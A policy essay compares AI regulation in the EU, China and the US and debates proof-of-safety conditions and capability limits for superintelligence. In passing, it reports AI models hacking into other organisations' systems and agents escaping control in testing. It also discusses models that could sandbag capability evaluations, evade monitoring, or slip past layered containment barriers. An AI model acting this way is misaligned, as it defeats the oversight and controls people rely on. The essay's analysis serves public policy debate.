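In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* explains that the starting date would depend on whether standards and other support were available. The proposal also set final dates after which the duties would apply anyway. The EU's legislators dropped the condition and kept the final dates. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original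 deadline.

Stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Other parts of the Act still apply, and The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the change as a general pause. The amendment also bans some additional practices.

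The main argument for the delay was that companies should have the standards before the duties apply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that standards are meant to turn legal requirements into concrete processes. Without them, a cautious company might spend heavily on the wrong precautions or keep a useful product off the market.

Civil society groups warned that the delay could substantially weaken oversight at a critical time, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026*. The digital rights network EDRi opposed the delay. The delay leaves people whose job applications are screened by software without the Act's protections on data quality for another 16 months.

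The delay also favours companies that waited. As late as May, Compliance Kit's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026) advised businesses to prepare for August because the postponement might not pass. Those that followed such advice paid for compliance earlier than their competitors. Ford faced the same risk with the 1975 exhaust limits, but the loss should be smaller here because the duties have not changed and the early work will still be useful.

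Some delay was reasonable, but the EU's fixed date doesn't guarantee that the standards will be ready. California's revised pistol-stamping rule takes effect only if the technology is ready. A fixed date has one advantage over such a condition, because companies help write European standards and, under the Commission's plan, could have delayed their own duties for a while by working slowly.

Many existing products may escape the rules for longer. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment clarifies that a company can keep selling the same model under the exemption if it has lawfully sold at least one unit by then. But systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply. Like California's older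 handguns, an unchanged product could stay on sale for years alongside newer ones that must meet the standard.

### From true content to better content

The Cyberspace Administration of China published its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The rules covered services that produce text, images, video and code, according to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", according to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

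A language model composes text by predicting likely words, so no developer could guarantee that everything it wrote would be true. The demand that all output be true also made little sense for some of the services it covered, since short stories and pictures of imaginary cities are not supposed to be true.

The final measures, issued that July, require developers to take effective steps, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability. A developer can meet this duty even if its model makes mistakes. But the government kept its absolute ban on certain content, including material that incites subversion or promotes terrorism. No developer could guarantee compliance with that ban either, because users can phrase a request in endless ways.

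### Chinese pass marks

Chinese officials made the ban workable by deciding how many failures to tolerate. Under the 2023 measures, a service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment. In February 2024, TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, explained how to carry one out in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

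| What the assessor tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
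| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Developers must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* traces this limit to a draft from October 2023. The EU's first draft had allowed no errors.

A national standard on the same subject, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. The compliance site Tech Jack Solutions lists the same two refusal marks for it. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators refer to such documents when enforcing the rules. Services can clearly meet the marks, since 302 had completed registration with the Cyberspace Administration by the end of 2024.

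The two refusal tests work well together because a model that refused every question would score 100% on the first but fail the second. Many of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by blocking sensitive subjects altogether.

A sample of 300 gives only a rough measure, though. A model passes if it refuses 285 of the 300 forbidden questions, but from that result an assessor could be 95% confident only that the model would answer less than about 7.6% of such questions. A model that answers 7% of them, and so should fail, has about a one in ten chance of passing. If its developer tested it on ten fresh samples and reported only the best result, the model would probably pass. Because the 2024 document lets developers assess themselves, it matters whether officials repeat the tests.

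A low failure rate can still mean many failures in a popular service. Suppose users ask 100 million questions a day, and one in 1,000 should be refused. A model that refuses 95% of these would still answer 5,000 forbidden questions every day. The 95% average also doesn't measure how often a determined user can get an answer by repeatedly rewording a request. A government may decide to accept a few thousand failures if the answers are only politically embarrassing, but a single failure might be too many if the answer explains how to make a biological weapon.

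The test results also depend on questions that the developer writes. A company could train its model to handle those questions without making it safer in general, although it has to keep the question bank up to date. A Chinese developer can't change the pass mark, whereas xAI deleted its own limit on dangerous answers.

Truth, the original concern of the 2023 draft, is only a small part of these tests. Two of the 31 risks concern inaccurate or unreliable content, and they apply mainly to sensitive services such as medical advice. The 2024 document requires at least 20 questions on each risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions contained only this minimum, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 questions on accuracy. A model could get all of them wrong and still pass, because the test allows 100 failures. A high score is therefore some evidence that a service usually avoids forbidden subjects,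 but very little that its answers are true.

### The White House accord

The US government has not set any pass marks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

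Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works, and an independent board committee will oversee the results. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

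The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

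Most of this is easy to achieve, since a company can form a team and sign a contract with an auditor within weeks. Under the accord, companies are also supposed to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which is far more ambitious. At least three signatories had recently failed to do this. Anthropic had already reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

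The January standards could turn that promise into something a company can meet and an auditor can check. Little is known about how demanding they will be. The White House describes them as "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This suggests that each company will write its own, although the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. The White House has not announced a required level of performance or a penalty for missing it. California's SB 53 at least lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own framework.

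The government's own study of AI risks may come too late to shape the first version of the companies' standards. In October the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on those risks, including how well developers can control their models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force has 120 days. If that period began with its first official meeting on 15 October, it ends in mid-February, about two weeks after the standards are due.

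The auditors may not make up for weak standards either. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or ask for a review that leaves out the biggest risks. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules, but New York's hiring audits had a similar weakness.

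Even a rigorous auditor will mainly check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. A company that gave its staff a week to explain a serious alert, instead of OpenAI's 30 minutes, could pass the same audit.

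## Proof of safety as a condition for building superintelligence

The companies that signed the White House accord mostly promised things they could do within months. Some scientists and campaigners want no one to build superintelligence, which they define as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is proof that it would be safe. They readily admit that no developer can meet this condition today.

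### A prohibition with two exit conditions

The Future of Life Institute released its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed the statement, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban.

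The sentence doesn't specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or how much risk would still qualify as safe. Public support is easier to measure. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a US poll by the institute in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If those people meant what they said, such an agreement would probably also create much of the public support.

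In the same poll, only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because some of the 95% might accept a regulated race.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) similarly said that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system unless they could "robustly align and control" it. Because this condition covers only deployment, a company could read it as permission to train and test such a system first. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, which is a good reason to apply the condition to development.

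### One in 100 million a year

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, signed the Statement and has also proposed an acceptable level of extinction risk. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if society accepts a one in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, then an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

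The interview quotes estimates of catastrophic risk from company leaders, including 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. These are not yearly figures, so they have to be converted. One way to arrive at Russell's result is to spread a 10% risk evenly over a century, which gives 0.1% a year:

0.001 / 0.00000001 = 100,000

With a ceiling of one in a billion, the answer is a million. If the 10% applied to a single decade, both answers would be ten times higher.

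Russell's nuclear figure is a thousand times stricter than the US regulator's figure for core damage, which is one in 10,000 years of operation. Applying his ratios to the regulator's figure would put the ceiling for extinction risk between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year. A yearly risk of 0.1% would still be 100 to 1,000 times too high.

His conclusion would therefore still hold if the limit on acceptable risk were much looser, but it depends on estimates that are little more than guesses. Russell told PC Gamer that he couldn't say where many of the estimates come from. He added that nothing the experts say gives any reason to believe the risk is close to one in 100 million a year.

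The ceiling looks less extreme when converted into expected deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance of extinction each year amounts to 82 expected deaths a year. But AI may also save lives. If it saved a million a year, an extinction risk of up to about one in 8,200 a year would be acceptable on a simple comparison of expected deaths. Supporters of a ceiling can answer that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and that most of the people at risk never agreed to take that risk.

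Russell told NDTV that he wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of harm. In 2023 he also proposed red lines, such as bans on AI systems that copy themselves or hack into other people's computers. A developer whose system crossed one would have to withdraw it immediately and pay 10% of its annual revenue, according to Fortune (2023). Russell expected these penalties to make companies design systems that comply.

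A rule against hacking is much easier to enforce than a ceiling on extinction risk, because a break-in leaves evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have broken such a rule in 2026. But fines can't deter companies from risking a catastrophe that would leave nobody to collect them. According to AInauten, Russell now asks that companies be licensed before they build or release the most advanced systems.

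### Why the developer would have to prove it

The argument for requiring proof of safety before licensing superintelligence begins with the fact that a failure could be irreversible. Airlines and nuclear operators became safer partly by learning from accidents, but nobody could learn from human extinction, so the rule would have to prevent the first failure.

The next step is to put the burden of proof on the developer, which chooses to create the risk, knows the system best and earns the profits. This has plenty of precedent. Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. They find that in all four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must show that their products are safe enough.

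Some developers may say that nobody knows how to comply. On this argument, that means either their system is too dangerous or they don't understand it well enough to tell. Both are reasons not to build it, so an inability to comply is useful information about the product.

This last step is the weakest. British regulators could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software, and if they had insisted on proof, they would have kept a useful aircraft on the ground. If proof of safety were always required, anyone could block any invention by imagining it might end the world. The argument needs a specific reason to think superintelligence is dangerous, as well as a lack of proof that it is safe.

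*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that developers cannot predict what their models will be able to do, and that a sufficiently capable model could deliberately fail the tests meant to reveal its abilities. The three are giving their own views, not those of the institute, which has long warned about superintelligence.

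A review of five company frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 compared the developers' task to crossing a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines they can detect, tries to improve the detector, and allows for mines it still misses. Most of the frameworks had some success with the first of these but not with the other two. None included a process for estimating how likely the company was to overlook a dangerous ability, or how much risk would remain after its precautions.

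Anthropic, for example, promised in its policy to make a compelling case that it had not left out any threat posing substantial risk. It left highly persuasive models out of the same policy because it did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood risk may still be large. They would have accepted an argument that the risk was below some stated percentage.

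They want developers to publish numerical estimates of total risk, even if the numbers are guesses, and to stop when the risk exceeds the expected benefits. Unlike Russell's ceiling, their test takes benefits into account. Anthropic has since moved some way towards them by publishing an overall assessment in its Risk Reports, but nobody can compare a rating of "low" with one in 100 million.

Publishing a risk estimate might not settle much. Collman and colleagues think that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence with today's understanding, and that nobody needs a formal assessment to see this. If a developer put the risk of disaster at one in a million, they would probably just conclude that the developer was overconfident.

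### What evidence could count

Testing can't show that a system meets Russell's ceiling, because the formula used for aircraft software would require 300 million years of operation without a failure.

Engineers usually support very small figures by combining several protections. Suppose a superintelligent system has four barriers around it, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail together is:

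0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100 million

This just meets the ceiling. But separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and a system trying to escape would look for a weakness the barriers share. If one flaw disabled all four, the risk could be close to 1%. Collman and colleagues make a similar point about computer security, where protecting 99% of the ways in may stop only 1% of attacks.

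The safety argument may also be wrong. Suppose reviewers estimate a one-in-1,000 chance that it contains a fundamental mistake, and a 10% chance of extinction if it does. The risk is then at least one in 10,000, even if the developer calculated a much smaller figure. To conclude that the risk is below a ceiling of one in 100 million, the reviewers would have to put the chance of such a mistake below one in 10 million. Few experts could justify that much confidence about a technology nobody has built.

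Physicists had better evidence for a comparable claim, that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. Before it started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create black holes that would swallow the Earth. The laboratory's reviewers replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Superintelligence has no such natural record. Russell's closest precedent, as the article *Stuart Russell* recounts it, is that gorillas now have no say in their own survival because humans are more intelligent.

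### Mathematical guarantees

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them Russell, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an approach based on this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system can affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
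- a verifier, which checks a proof that the system will meet the specification in every situation the world model covers, or will fail to do so with no more than a stated probability

Suppose an AI system writes a program to control the chlorine in a city's water. The world model describes the pipes and pumps, and the specification sets the safe range of chlorine. The city can check the proof that the program keeps chlorine within that range, even if it doesn't understand or trust the system that wrote the program. Because the guarantee can be a probability, it could in principle show that a system meets a numerical ceiling on risk.

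Critics doubt that the approach would work for the most serious dangers. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to symbols and not to the world they describe. He thinks these threats involve too much physical detail to model, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. In the water example, the proof would not cover an AI system that persuaded an engineer to replace the program.

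Writing the specification is just as difficult. The safe range for chlorine is a pair of numbers, but nobody has a formula for "does not harm people". A mistake in the specification can be fatal even if the proof is perfect. The Boeing 737 MAX software, for example, did what its specification required and still contributed to fatal crashes.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's recent models have begun to solve open mathematical problems. Finding the proofs may soon be the easy part, and AI could also help write the world model and the specification. But people would still have to decide whether the specification expressed what they wanted, because a proof can't settle that. Guarantees are therefore a promising way to license narrow tools such as the chlorine controller, but so far a poor one for a superintelligence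 that can act almost anywhere.

### Who would judge, and where developers might go

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023) would require developers to satisfy government-appointed experts, as drug companies must satisfy the FDA, and to calculate the probabilities of various harms, allowing for deliberate attacks. Developers would have to immediately pause any system that did not meet the standards. Until governments set up an international agency, the most advanced systems would also need approval from the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto them.

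FDA reviewers can look at trials of thousands of patients. Experts on superintelligence would have no comparable trial, so their decisions would depend heavily on whom the government appointed. A panel that shared the MIRI writers' views might never approve anything, while a panel close to the industry might approve the first application. AI regulators under pressure to approve a product could also keep the ceiling but stop measuring products against it, as aviation regulators did with software.

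Developers might also leave for countries with laxer rules. A drug company can't avoid the FDA by moving its laboratories, because it still needs approval to sell in the United States. But a developer that used superintelligence only for its own research would not need American customers. An accident abroad could still kill Americans, so one country's ceiling would give limited protection unless the other countries able to build such systems adopted it too.

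Moving would not be simple, since the largest training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips. A few governments could probably control most of these chips for now, but better methods will reduce the number a developer needs. The institute's plan allows for this by letting the international agency lower the amount of computing that triggers its rules.

A common rule would at least help developers who want to stop. Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would take their place and investors would remove them (Fortune, 2026). Countries face the same problem with each other, and no national licence can solve it.

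### A hidden ban or an open one

Signatories disagree about whether to call the Statement a ban. Russell wrote that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. In practice the two descriptions are equivalent, because a requirement that nobody can meet stops the work until somebody is able to meet it.

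The Statement openly calls for a "prohibition" and gives the conditions for ending it. A numerical ceiling is easier to disguise. A legislator could present it as ordinary licensing, and voters might support it believing that companies only had to take more care. Russell has been open in interviews about how far he thinks developers are from complying, but a statute would not include his assessment.

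A ceiling on risk gives engineers a target, which a plain moratorium doesn't. It also gives them a reason to produce a favourable estimate, and without good evidence nobody could show that the estimate was wrong. As long as no developer can credibly estimate the risk, an open moratorium seems more honest and harder to evade on paper.

However, an open-ended moratorium can outlast the reason for it, as the Delaney Clause has for some food additives. California's revised pistol rule guards against this by naming the department that must decide whether the technology is available and setting a deadline for the decision. A law based on the Statement would need to add a decision-maker and a deadline, since the Statement specifies neither.

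### OpenAI's proposed limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a more flexible condition on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

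Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. This goes further than OpenAI's position a year earlier, which concerned deployment. They also warned that AI far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were "perfectly aligned", with exactly the goals its makers intended (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, even a proof that a system had good goals would not be enough to ensure human control.

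The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is far easier to investigate than the probability of extinction. But that limit could be hard to meet. OpenAI has reported that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and California's attorney general sued the company in November, alleging that it had lost control of AI agents at least 80 times in testing.

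Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since any sensible moratorium would also end when the evidence improved. But the Statement's signatories would leave the decision to end a moratorium to scientists and the public, whereas OpenAI has so far asked the developers to agree among themselves.

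### Whether perplexity can set the limit

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. If p is the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next, then:

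loss = the average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better predictions. On OpenAI's private code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. According to The Rupture Brief, Pachocki expects the next important range to be 0.68 to 0.70, where perplexity is about 2.0.

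The measure has some support outside OpenAI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure to track and to base limits on. A developer can calculate it precisely, without the slow trials and disputed judgements that tests for biological weapons risk require.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it does not register what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. His figures, as reported by oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), include four OpenAI models:

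| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so a limit based on loss would have missed most of the progress in between.

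Kaplan also warns that developers could change the number by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. Each company uses its own code, so only the rates of improvement can be compared between companies, not the figures themselves. A cap on pretraining would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements, so Kaplan's objections count most against a limit based on loss alone. Choosing the number is a harder problem. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If so, nobody can say in advance that 0.70 is safe and 0.68 is not. The scale also doesn't show how far a model exceeds people, and *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) disputes that intelligence comes in amounts at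 all.

Kaplan would instead track measures such as general ability, skill at evading monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. His measures are closer to the danger but harder to define, as Anthropic found when it repeatedly rewrote its threshold for automated research. Skill at evasion is especially hard to test, because a model that is good enough at evasion could hide that skill from the evaluators.
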